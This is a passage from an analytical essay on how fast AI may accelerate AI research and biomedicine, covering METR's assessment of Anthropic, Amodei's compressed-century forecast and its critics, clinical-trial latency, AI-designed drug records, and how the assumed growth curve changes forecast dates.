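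METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that growth in computing power did not explain the change. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

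Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, with no change of pace before or after it. The case for a lasting speed-up depends on unreleased models.

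If the pace really has doubled, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If computing power grows as before, software alone has to supply the whole speed-up, so it must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra allows for 2 to 3.
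2. Better software comes from researchers' work and from experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments have not sped up, researchers must work at the square of that rate, or 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing. Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up from AI at about 12-fold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the other figure. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Today's models are far better, so AI may well be helping a great deal, but the agreement between the two figures is weak evidence for either.

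The third step matters most for the shape of the curve. In the feedback model, a single large boost to research effort doubles the growth rate at once. With φ below 1, growth then slows back towards its old rate unless effort keeps rising faster than it used to. We would therefore see a doubled pace over one year at the start of either an explosion or a temporary speed-up. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, and calls this the naive extrapolation. To support that extrapolation, the pace would have to keep rising without faster growth in computing power.

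By contrast, Google's October report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), concludes that AI research has not accelerated significantly from end to end, and that humans remain involved even though AI has automated some components. Decrypt's article on the report, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), adds that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in a late November interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

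Both statements could be true. If φ is below 1, a laboratory needs growing research effort to keep progress steady, and AI may be supplying that growth. AI would then be a major reason for Google's gains without making them any faster than before. Alternatively, the situation may have changed between October and late November, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing the same evidence more generously.

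Speeding up one part of research also has a limited effect on the whole. If writing code takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project finishes only 1.4 times as fast. Researchers spend the rest of the time choosing what to try, waiting for experiments and working out what the results mean.

Naam gives a reason to think that people still do most of the work in these other parts. Extrapolation from benchmarks suggests that the best models in September should have completed, with an 80% success rate, tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. OpenAI's estimate from its own research work was about 12 minutes, and Google's was about 9 minutes, so the extrapolated figure is 133 times the first and 177 times the second. Reliable help with 12-minute tasks can save a researcher a lot of time, but it is far from the fully automated research that Eth and Davidson assume.

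Naam also criticises Anthropic for withholding the data that would show whether Anthropic is different. Anthropic may be ahead, or METR's measure may reflect the same kind of well-defined task on which benchmark results exceed performance in ordinary work. OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. If that figure starts to double as quickly as METR's horizons, it would be much better evidence of a working feedback loop than further gains on benchmarks.

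## How much faster AI can make biology

A programmer can test AI-written code within minutes, but a doctor who wants to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks has to wait for some patients to have them. Amodei nevertheless predicts that AI will bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". Most of his critics accept that AI will be very capable but dispute how much of biology's slowness comes from a shortage of intelligence.

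### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei measures his forecast from the arrival of "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and can run laboratory equipment or direct the people who do. Developers could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Such a system would do nearly everything biologists do, including inventing methods and choosing experiments, whereas critics often picture AI as a tool for analysing data that people have already collected.

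His argument has four premises:

1. A few major discoveries, about one a year, drive most of the progress in biology.
2. A shortage of talented researchers limits how often these discoveries come.
3. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.
4. Clinical trials, which test treatments in people, go much faster when a treatment works well.

Amodei guesses from the first three premises that powerful AI could make major discoveries at least ten times as often. He relies on the fourth to argue that those discoveries would become medicine within the same few years.

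Amodei limits his estimate to a tenfold speedup partly because of latency, the time an experiment or trial takes that more thinking cannot shorten. Researchers can learn some things only by trying them, often several times in a row. He therefore doubts that a century of progress could happen in one year. He is open to 1,000 years' worth in 5 to 10 years, though, because he thinks latency delays the first results by a fixed amount but does little to limit how many projects can run at once.

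The forecast is for a jump in speed, which could happen on either an exponential or an S-curve. If a field would have grown by 3% a year, compressing a century of progress into a decade multiplies its level about 19-fold. If the field is instead halfway up a logistic curve that started at 10% growth a year, it would normally take 22 years to climb from 50% to 90% of its ceiling. At ten times the speed, that climb would take 2.2 years, and the rest of the decade would add less than 10% of the ceiling.

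How much a compressed century achieves also depends on how fast the field was already progressing. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year, infers that we are on track to eliminate most cancer this century, and thinks reductions of 95% or more are possible. At that rate, the death rate would fall by 87% in a century, and the 95% reduction he thinks possible would take 148 years.

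### Whether talent is the scarce input

Amodei's main evidence for the second premise is the 25-year delay in using CRISPR to edit genes. People who develop drugs, however, describe a shortage of money for testing and development rather than of ideas. In *AI After Drug Development*, an interview about work at the cancer-drug startup Noetik, Mahajan says that companies very rarely lack interesting ideas at the start, but that testing each one is enormously expensive. In Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, Ben Liu, who runs the drug developer Formation Bio, says that when he offered a promising drug candidate to the pharmaceutical industry, he heard that it already had more good drugs than it could afford to develop.

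Amodei could reply that these are different shortages, because Liu and Mahajan are discussing candidate drugs and he is mostly discussing new tools and techniques. An industry can have too many candidate drugs and still lack an idea as useful as CRISPR. That reply works for basic research but not for forecasts about cures, because every new treatment developed with a better tool has to join the same queue for testing.

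A second objection is that AI would lack the data to learn from. The online publication Transformer points out that AlphaFold's developers had the Protein Data Bank's uniform measurements, and that biologists already knew how to check the answers. No such archive exists for cancer, which is more than 200 different diseases. Measuring a cell's contents usually kills it, which makes it hard to track how a tumour's cells change as they become resistant to a drug. Old records seldom supply the missing data. Mahajan explains that the company running a typical cancer trial measures only the one or two biological markers it cares about and may then throw the tissue away.

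Amodei answers that intelligence can also help build the instruments that collect better data. Some recent advances fit this. McCarty describes Live-seq, a technique in which researchers draw a tiny drop of fluid from a living cell and read the RNA in it without killing the cell. Recursion, a drug company that trains AI on pictures of cells, used to dye the cells, which generally required killing them first. According to Mahajan, the company found that its models did just as well with ordinary microscope images, so it can now follow the same cells for weeks.

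But both methods study cells outside the body, and the most important measurements take the longest. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that it isn't practical to scale up measurements of primate lifespan.

The weak disease models that Scannell complains about make this problem worse. If a laboratory test is a poor guide to what happens in patients, an AI trained on its results will get better at designing drugs that pass the test. Amodei hopes AI will help develop more accurate tests in cells, animals or simulations. This is plausible, and Scannell's calculations suggest that even a small improvement would be very valuable. But researchers can confirm that a new test is better only by comparing its predictions with results in people, so progress on disease models still depends partly on the pace of trials.

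### The speed of laboratory work

McCarty shares much of Amodei's optimism but thinks laboratory work, more than computation, holds biology back. Putting a new gene into cells can take a week, and that delay matters most when each experiment depends on the last. A laboratory with 100 independent designs can test them all in the same week. If each design depends on the previous result, the 100 tests take almost two years.

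Suppose a project needs 50 one-week rounds of experiments, and biologists now spend three weeks between rounds interpreting the results and planning the next test. The project takes 200 weeks. An AI that did the thinking instantly would reduce this to 50 weeks, a fourfold speed-up. For a tenfold speed-up, it would also have to skip 30 of the rounds or make each round much shorter.

Laboratory work also goes wrong in ways that are hard to automate. McCarty gives an example from Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse. Rodriques's laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining a project. To catch the problem, a robot would have had to notice an oily film on a dish without being told to look for one. The AI that Amodei describes could instruct people instead of robots, but then the number of skilled people would limit the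 number of experiments.

None of these limits is permanent. McCarty suggests cloning genes without growing them in living cells, which could save a day or two per experiment. The non-profit E11 Bio hopes to map all the connections in a mouse's brain for under $100 million, a project the Wellcome Trust had expected to cost $10 billion and take 17 years. McCarty believes biologists could remove such bottlenecks without AI, but would probably do it sooner with it.

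Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* reports that the San Francisco startup Capable has already shortened one part of the process and can go from designing a drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its system's six components uses AI to design drugs. Capable also built its own animal facility, arranged approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

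Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory and not from AI. That seems right, but it also counts against the pessimists. Much of the delay that Capable removed was queueing and paperwork, which people can reduce with money and planning, so the true latency of such experiments is shorter than their usual duration suggests. (A test that finishes within a day still can't show what a drug does to a mouse over a year.)

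### Why trials are slow

The fourth premise has attracted the most detailed criticism. Amodei argues that trials take so long mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect small benefits. In an interview, he suggested that trials might take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A company that is confident in its drug still has to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait to see how the disease progresses.

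Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat with its ovaries removed. Osteoporosis drugs succeed in 83.7% of Phase III trials, the large final tests before approval, compared with 57.8% for drugs in general. On Scannell's theory, the disease should be attractive to companies, but only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

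A company has to show that its drug prevents fractures, which are rare and unpredictable, so a Phase III trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

A reader's comment on Asimov Press, which published Teslo's essay, objects that a miracle drug would not need such a trial. If every patient with a chronic disease were healthy by every measure a few months later, doctors would hardly need 15 years of studies. The statistics of trials largely support this. A standard approximation for the number of fractures that a trial must record is:

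n ≈ 42/(ln h)²

Here h is the fracture rate among patients on the drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. The 42 assumes two groups of equal size, the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. If a drug prevents 30% of fractures, h is 0.7 and the trial needs about 330 fractures. If it prevents 90%, h is 0.1 and the trial needs about eight, though the approximation is rough for numbers this small.

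If 1% of people in the comparison group break a bone each year, a trial of 10,000 people would record 330 fractures in almost four years. With the stronger drug, it would record eight in less than two months. Amodei is therefore right that very effective drugs can be tested much faster. But the calculation leaves out the time needed to recruit patients, any delay before the drug takes effect, and the time needed to discover side effects that appear slowly.

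Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. Those vaccines were very effective, but the trials also took place during a pandemic, when infections were common. A drug that prevents Alzheimer's could be just as effective and still take many years to test, because healthy volunteers take that long to develop the disease.

Researchers can shorten the wait by using a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. Bone density is a surrogate for fractures, but Teslo reports that qualifying it for osteoporosis trials took 12 years. Data were scattered among companies, nobody had much incentive to pay for a measure that competitors could also use, and the regulatory process was long and unclear. AI could help find new surrogates, but it would not remove those obstacles.

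The length of trials also affects which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that around 92% of FDA approvals for blood cancers relied on short-term surrogates, compared with about half for solid tumours, and that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending. If AI improves drugs but trials stay slow, we should expect the most progress on diseases where results come quickly, and much less on ageing.

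Amodei and Teslo both want regulators to change. According to Transformer, Amodei has called for them to fast-track drugs that work exceptionally well. Teslo focuses more on small early trials, in which researchers learn how a drug behaves in the body and gather the human data that AI needs. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the regulator is notified. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that this gets drugs to the first patients about twice as fast as in the United States.

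### The latency calculation

The effect of slow trials on a single drug is simple to calculate. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026) puts the median time in clinical development at 8.3 years and the whole path from research to approval at 12 to 15 years. If T is the total time, c the time in trials and s the speed-up of everything else, the project as a whole becomes faster by a factor of:

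T/(c + (T − c)/s)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If T is 12 years and c is 8.3, the work outside trials takes 3.7 years. Making that work ten times faster cuts it to 0.37 years and the total to 8.7 years, so the whole process becomes only 1.4 times as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, the process would be only 1.45 times as fast. If T is 15 years instead, the tenfold speed-up makes the process 1.7 times as fast.

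| Work outside trials | Trials | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 years | 8.3 years | 12 years | none |
| ten times faster | 8.3 years | 8.7 years | 1.4 times |
| ten times faster | 20% shorter | 7.0 years | 1.7 times |
| ten times faster | half as long | 4.5 years | 2.7 times |
| ten times faster | 1 year | 1.4 years | 8.8 times |

The 20% in the third row is close to an estimate OpenAI cites, that AI could cut clinical timelines by more than 20% through better trial design, faster recruitment and earlier warnings of failure. The last row uses Amodei's one-year trials. Trial length therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference between a modest gain and something close to his tenfold speed-up, and it is what he and Teslo disagree about most.

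### Why output can grow faster than projects shorten

A drug that takes 8.7 years to develop does not stop companies from developing ten times as many drugs at once. If K drugs are in trials at any time, each stays there for an average of L years and a share p of them succeeds, the number of approvals per year is:

(K/L)·p

These factors multiply. The following table doubles each one in turn, starting from a 7.9% chance that a drug gets from its first trial to approval, which is OpenAI's figure.

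| Change | Length of one project | Approvals per year |
|---|---|---|
| Work outside trials ten times faster | 8.7 years | unchanged |
| Twice as many drugs in trials at once | 12 years | 2 times |
| Success rate rises from 7.9% to 15.8% | 12 years | 2 times |
| Trials take half as long | 7.9 years | 2 times |
| All four | 4.5 years | 8 times |

With all four changes, output rises eightfold, but a single project becomes only 2.7 times faster. More parallel projects and higher success rates increase the number of cures without shortening any one drug's development. Faster laboratory work shortens development but adds no approvals on its own, because drugs that leave the laboratory sooner still need places in trials.

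The table's estimates are somewhat optimistic. Failed drugs leave trials early, so a higher success rate keeps more drugs in trials for longer. Running twice as many trials also requires twice as many patients and research sites, and Liu's story suggests the industry is already short of money for this.

Success rates are probably the most promising of these factors. Mahajan says that about 95% of cancer drugs fail and would count a fall to 70% as success for Noetik. That would raise the share that succeed from 5% to 30%, giving six times as many drugs from the same number of trials. Noetik tries to predict which patients will respond to a drug. If only a fifth of patients respond, the average benefit across all patients is a fifth of the benefit to responders, and a trial needs about 25 times as many people to detect it as a trial of responders alone. Choosing the right patients could therefore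 make trials smaller and more successful. It could also help drugs already in trials.

Latency still matters for a forecast that covers only one decade. Suppose that approvals continue at today's rate until the first drugs from the faster system are ready after D years, and then run at m times that rate. The number of years' worth of approvals in the first decade is:

D + m·(10 − D)

With all four changes, D is 4.5 and m is 8, so the decade produces about 48 years' worth of new drugs, close to the bottom of Amodei's range. Without shorter trials, D is 8.7 and m is 4, and the decade produces only 14 years' worth. This simple model leaves out any help for drugs already in trials, and it counts drugs without accounting for how good they are. But it shows that achieving 50 years of medical progress in ten would require much shorter trials, as well as better drugs and more of them.

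Making a century's worth of basic discoveries in a decade requires less than also getting their benefits to patients in that time. Biologists could invent ten times as many techniques during the decade, even if most of the benefits didn't reach patients until the next one.

### Evidence from proteins, genomes and laboratories

AI has already sped up several steps of biological research. OpenAI cites a 2025 study in which researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45% to 49% more experimental protein structures than comparable colleagues. That is a large gain for a single tool, though some of it may be due to other differences between early adopters and their colleagues.

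In November 2026, OpenAI tested whether GPT-6.2, a general-purpose AI model, could design proteins. The model designed the shapes of very small proteins by reasoning and writing code, while specialised biology models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding to all five target proteins. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, lists the targets, which include PD-L1 and VEGF-A, and reports that 35 of the 322 designs (10.9%) bound.

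The hit rate was below the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. The two figures come from separate experiments, so they are only loosely comparable. GPT-6 did better when it redesigned the sequences of existing proteins. Of 182 redesigned nanobodies (small antibodies), 128 still bound their targets, as did 179 of 272 antibody fragments. A newer internal model scored 43.7% on a computer benchmark, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but nobody has yet confirmed those designs in a laboratory.

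Finding a protein that binds is a cheap step in developing a drug, though it is impressive that a general-purpose model can design one at all. The gene for a 100-amino-acid protein costs $27, so at a hit rate of 10.9%, the DNA for each successful binder costs around $250. A perfect hit rate would save a little over $220 per binder, while a Phase III trial can cost $500 million. Better design will matter much more if it also produces proteins that work in patients.

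Anthropic's enzyme discovery shows a similar gap between finding something and using it. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that about 950 copies of Claude searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. As of early October, nobody knew what the system did. As with CRISPR, noticing such a system is only the first step towards a useful tool, and a faster search shortens only that step.

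How much of the discovery was new is also disputed. Rodríguez Mestre, a scientist who had studied the subject at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, according to the original report of the dispute, the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Even if Anthropic's account is correct, a human team had already reached much the same result, so AI did little to speed up this discovery.

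AI has also begun to plan and interpret laboratory experiments. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reported the first such result for GPT-5 and noted that AI had advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics. FutureHouse's AI system Robin proposed a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Blekhman says Robin did in hours the reading and analysis that would usually take a research team weeks or months.

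A comment on Blekhman's essay adds that the laboratory replaced the cells and materials Robin had specified with ones that were easier to get. It also suggests that researchers testing an AI system's top-ranked candidates could include a few lower-ranked ones. If the top-ranked candidates don't succeed more often, the system is producing ideas faster without improving the choice of what to test.

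### The record of AI-designed drugs

The best early evidence on cures comes from trials of drugs that companies discovered with AI. The 2024 analysis *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* found that 80% to 90% of these drugs succeeded in Phase I, which mainly tests safety. According to ProMarket, the historical norm is about half, and the analysis covered about two dozen molecules. In Phase II, the first real test of whether a drug helps patients, the success rate was about 40%, similar to the historical average.

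BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* interprets the same rates more favourably, because the industry's current Phase II average is only 29%. But it notes that AI-focused companies had completed just ten trials. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, so the Phase II figure can't show whether AI-designed drugs are better, worse or the same.

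At typical success rates of 50%, 29% and 58% for the three phases, about 8% of drugs tested are approved. If the AI rates of 85% in Phase I and 40% in Phase II held, and Phase III stayed at 58%, about 20% would be approved, more than twice as many. If the right baseline for Phase II is 40% rather than 29%, the gain is 1.7 times and comes entirely from Phase I. Either way, the effect on medicine so far would be small, since IntuitionLabs reports that only about 1% of drugs in clinical development came from AI at the time of the analysis.

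AI has shortened the early stages of some projects. OpenAI says that Insilico Medicine took a drug for a fatal lung disease from the start of the project to its first human trial in under 30 months. If this stage usually takes 3.7 years, as in the calculation above, that saves about 14 months out of a total of 12 years. The drug, rentosertib, has since had encouraging results in a small Phase II trial of 71 patients over 12 weeks (Shimabukuro, 2026).

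No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, which the FDA should decide on in early 2027. Its discoverers used physics simulations as well as machine learning, and people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug, so even an approval would not settle much. Other candidates have failed, including one that Schrödinger, a company that designs drugs by computer, stopped developing in August 2025 after two patients died from the treatment, according to IntuitionLabs.

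Amodei has conceded that AI companies have not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. But the time drugs take to develop also delays the evidence. The AI-designed drugs now finishing trials come from tools of several years ago, far weaker than today's and nothing like the system he describes. If current models design much better drugs, the first sign should be a higher success rate in Phase II, and it will take several years for enough of those drugs to get that far.

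## How the assumed curve changes the date

Two forecasters can agree on a field's current level and rate of improvement, yet predict dates more than a century apart for the same goal. Suppose a field is at level 1, the goal is level 10, and the field is growing at a continuous rate of 5% a year, so its current slope is 0.05. Forecasters can estimate the level and slope from the record so far, but they have to assume the shape of the curve.

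### Six dates from one starting point

If the goal is G and the present growth rate is g, the equations of the four curves give these times to reach it:

- Hyperbolic: (1 − 1/G)/g
- Exponential: ln(G)/g
- Straight line: (G − 1)/g
- Logistic with a ceiling L above G: ((L − 1)/(g·L)) · ln(G·(L − 1)/(L − G))

For G = 10 and g = 0.05, the exponential takes 2.303/0.05, or 46 years, to reach the goal, and the straight line takes 9/0.05, or 180 years. The table gives the years for this goal and four others.

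| Curve | Level 1.1 | Level 1.5 | Level 2 | Level 10 | Level 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 1.8 | 6.7 | 10 | 18 | 19.8 |
| Exponential | 1.9 | 8.1 | 14 | 46 | 92 |
| Logistic, ceiling 20 | 1.9 | 8.2 | 14 | 56 | never |
| Logistic, ceiling 12 | 1.9 | 8.3 | 14 | 73 | never |
| Straight line | 2.0 | 10 | 20 | 180 | 1,980 |
| Logistic, ceiling 2 | 2.0 | 11 | never | never | never |

In the last row, the field is at its inflection point today. All six curves reach level 1.1 within about ten weeks of one another, but the first reaches level 10 after 18 years and at least one never does. The curves start with the same level and slope, so they differ only in how they bend, and the effect of a bend grows roughly with the square of the elapsed time. The hyperbola is 1% above the straight line after two years, a third above it after ten, and infinite after 20.

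An error in the growth rate, g, changes the date much less than the choice of curve does. Every formula divides by g, so if the true rate is 4% instead of 5%, each date is 25% further away, and the exponential takes 58 years instead of 46. Choosing the hyperbola instead of the straight line changes the date tenfold.

Waiting for more data helps to distinguish only some of the curves. After ten years, the exponential is at 1.65 and the logistic curve with a ceiling of 12 is at 1.63, a gap of just over 1%, yet they reach level 10 at dates 27 years apart.

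The assumed curve also determines how much the forecast date depends on the difficulty of the goal. On the hyperbola, level 100 comes less than two years after level 10, so the forecast date for a cure hardly depends on which of the two levels it requires. On the straight line, the gap is 1,800 years.

### Turning several curves into one forecast

A forecaster who can't choose between the curves can give each one a probability. The probabilities below are invented.

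| Curve | Probability | Years to level 10 | Total chance of success by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 15% | 18 | 15% |
| Exponential | 30% | 46 | 45% |
| Logistic, ceiling 20 | 15% | 56 | 60% |
| Logistic, ceiling 12 | 15% | 73 | 75% |
| Straight line | 10% | 180 | 85% |
| Logistic, ceiling 2 | 15% | never | 85% |

The median is 56 years, since the total first passes 50% there. There is no mean, because a mean needs a number of years for every case and "never" isn't one. (Counting it as infinity makes the mean infinite, however small its probability.)

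Some forecasters avoid this problem by averaging only the cases in which the field reaches the goal, which here gives 63 years. But that average can fall when a forecaster becomes more pessimistic. If the forecaster moves the straight line's 10% to the ceiling of 2, the average drops from 63 years to 48, because it no longer includes the straight line, the slowest case that reaches the goal. The median stays at 56 years.

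The median is stable only against changes far from the middle of the distribution. If the forecaster instead shifts 10% of the probability from the ceiling of 2 to the exponential, the chance of success within 46 years rises to 55% and the median falls by ten years. If "never" has more than half the probability, the median is also "never". Reporting the chance of success by several dates is safer. In this example, the chance is 15% within 20 years, 45% within 50 and 75% within 100.

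Averaging the levels of the curves instead of their dates gives a much worse answer. The average level reaches 10 after 19.6 years because the hyperbola is above 50 by then, but the chance that the field has reached 10 by that date is only 15%. Even if the hyperbola had a probability of 1%, the average would become infinite in year 20.

The list of curves matters as much as the probabilities. Suppose that after ten years the field has reached 1.64, measured to within 3%. That rules out the hyperbola, the straight line and the ceiling of 2. It also seems to rule out "never", but only because the list omits a logistic curve with a ceiling of 8. That curve would be at 1.62, which also fits the measurement, and it never reaches 10.

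### Forecasts of a 150-year lifespan

Amodei's claim that a doubling of lifespan is "on trend" is an exponential forecast. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* quotes the conditional version he gave at the World Economic Forum in Davos. If one believes that doubling the human lifespan would otherwise take 100 years, and that AI can do a century of biology in five to ten, the doubling might take five to ten years. The argument assumes that lifespan would double without AI, and uses AI only to shorten the time it takes.

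By Amodei's figures, life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century. The same history supports other premises. The next century could bring the same percentage gain or the same number of added years, or the rise could slow towards a ceiling. For the third case, the table uses a logistic curve with the same starting slope (0.35 years per year) and an assumed ceiling of 100, which is generous if nobody learns to slow ageing.

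| Assumption | Life expectancy after another century of progress | Progress needed to reach 150, at the old pace | The same, with AI ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same percentage gain | 141 | 110 years | 11 years |
| Same gain in years | 110 | 214 years | 21 years |
| Ceiling of 100 | 95 | never | never |

Even the exponential version falls nine years short of 150 after a century, because 40 to 75 is slightly less than a doubling.

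The first two rows differ in whether the gain grows with the lifespan people already have. It is hard to see why it would, since adding a year of life is no easier in a population that lives to 75 than in one that lives to 40. Medical knowledge might compound, but record life expectancy rose in a nearly straight line as that knowledge grew, so the second row, where the gain doesn't grow, is the more natural reading of "on trend".

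The third row differs from the others in its assumption about whether doctors will be able to slow ageing itself. If the ceiling is 100, research that goes ten times as fast still only reaches 100, so the forecast also needs a new kind of treatment, as Amodei accepts. The 20th-century trend gives almost no indication of when that treatment will come. Amodei guesses that researchers most need reliable biomarkers (measurable signs) of ageing, so that trials don't have to wait for people to grow old.

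Amodei also suggests that a lifespan of 150 might bring "escape velocity", at which medicine adds years to people's lives faster than they use them up. In a simple model, someone has R years left and medicine adds g years for every year that passes, so that person's remaining time is:

R/(1 − g)

A person with 30 years left would live another 40 years if g is 0.25, another 300 if g is 0.9, and indefinitely if g is 1. As with the hyperbola, a small difference in the assumed rate makes an enormous difference to the outcome. Here g applies to people who are already old, so we can infer little about it from past gains that came from saving children.

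### A dispute over anti-ageing research

Around 2020, two people debated online whether donors should pay for research on ageing. The advocate gave a 90% chance that at least one drug of a type then under study, such as those that clear out worn-out cells, would add five or more healthy years if people started taking it young enough. The advocate also thought money was the main obstacle, since only about $100 million of the US National Institutes of Health's $45 billion budget went to basic research on treating ageing.

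The sceptic thought it quite plausible that the FDA would approve some anti-ageing treatment by 2030, but expected the known approaches to add at most a decade or two of healthy life. Results had been weaker in larger and more complex animals, and enthusiasts had made a similar case in the 1980s and 1990s. If powerful treatments did exist in 50 years, the sceptic argued, the most likely reason would be that technology as a whole had sped up, perhaps because of AI, and ageing research had sped up with it.

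A small calculation shows how much depends on that last point. Suppose that a powerful treatment needs N years of research at today's pace, and that after A years all research becomes m times as fast. The treatment then arrives after:

A + (N − A)/m years

| Research needed at today's pace | No speed-up | Tenfold from year 15 | Tenfold from year 35 | Twofold from year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 60 | 19.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
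| 100 years | 100 | 23.5 | 41.5 | 57.5 |

Suppose an optimist thinks solving ageing would take 60 years at the current pace of research, and a pessimist thinks it would take 100. Their dates are 40 years apart. If AI made research ten times faster starting now, the dates would be only four years apart, and delaying that speed-up by 20 years would push both back by 18. In this example, the forecast date depends more on when AI speeds up research than on how hard ageing is to solve.

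The sceptic's point also weakens the case for funding the research now. An extra five years' worth of work done today brings the treatment five years closer if research continues at its current speed, but only six months closer if it later becomes ten times as fast.

The advocate replied that around 100,000 people a day die of ageing, and that a drug that gave everyone ten more years could keep some 400 million of them alive until AI cured it. That is a good reason to want modest treatments early, if the drug reaches people quickly. The sceptic noted that new vaccines have often taken decades to reach people.

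The twofold column may be more realistic for medicine because trials take so long. In that column, the optimist and the pessimist are still 20 years apart, and it again matters how hard ageing is to treat.

### How soon AI could do a month of work

METR's time horizons allow the same kind of calculation for AI. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so going from 8-hour tasks to month-long ones takes log₂(167/8), or 4.4, doublings. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* gives a doubling time of seven months, so this would take 31 months. With a doubling time of four months, it would take 18 months.

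*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates that the doubling time fell from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. This could be a single change from a slower exponential to a faster one, or growth whose rate keeps rising, so the next table includes doubling times that get steadily shorter. It also includes some that get longer.

| Doublings, starting from 8 hours | Months until 167 hours (a month of work) | Months until 2,000 hours (a year of work) |
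|---|---|---|
| Every 7 months | 31 | 56 |
| Every 4 months | 18 | 32 |
| 4 months, then each 10% shorter | 15 | 23 |
| 4 months, then each 10% longer | 21 | 45 |
| Horizon levels off at 100 hours | never | never |

Month-long tasks are only four doublings away, so the date moves by only about three months if doublings speed up or slow down. For year-long tasks, the dates for the two cases are 22 months apart. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the task horizon would become infinite after 40 months.

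The two constant rates can already be compared on one forecast. *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a lecture from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, used the seven-month doubling time to predict that by early 2027 AI would succeed half the time at a full day's intellectual work. The best model in February 2025 had a horizon of just under an hour, about three doublings short of a working day. Doubling every four months, the horizon would have reached a working day around March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so the four-month rate was nearly right and the seven-month rate was most of a year too late.

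If the best models' time horizon passed eight hours around the start of 2026, month-long tasks would follow in mid-2027 at the faster rate and in the summer of 2028 at the slower one. But the faster rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly moving computing power into reinforcement learning, and they can't keep raising its share once it is large.

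Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, expects AI progress to slow for a different reason. By 2030 the AI industry is on track to use a huge fraction of the world's chip and memory output, and after that it can no longer grow by diverting supply from phones and gaming. At either rate, AI can do month-long tasks before then, so this slowdown would affect only later milestones.

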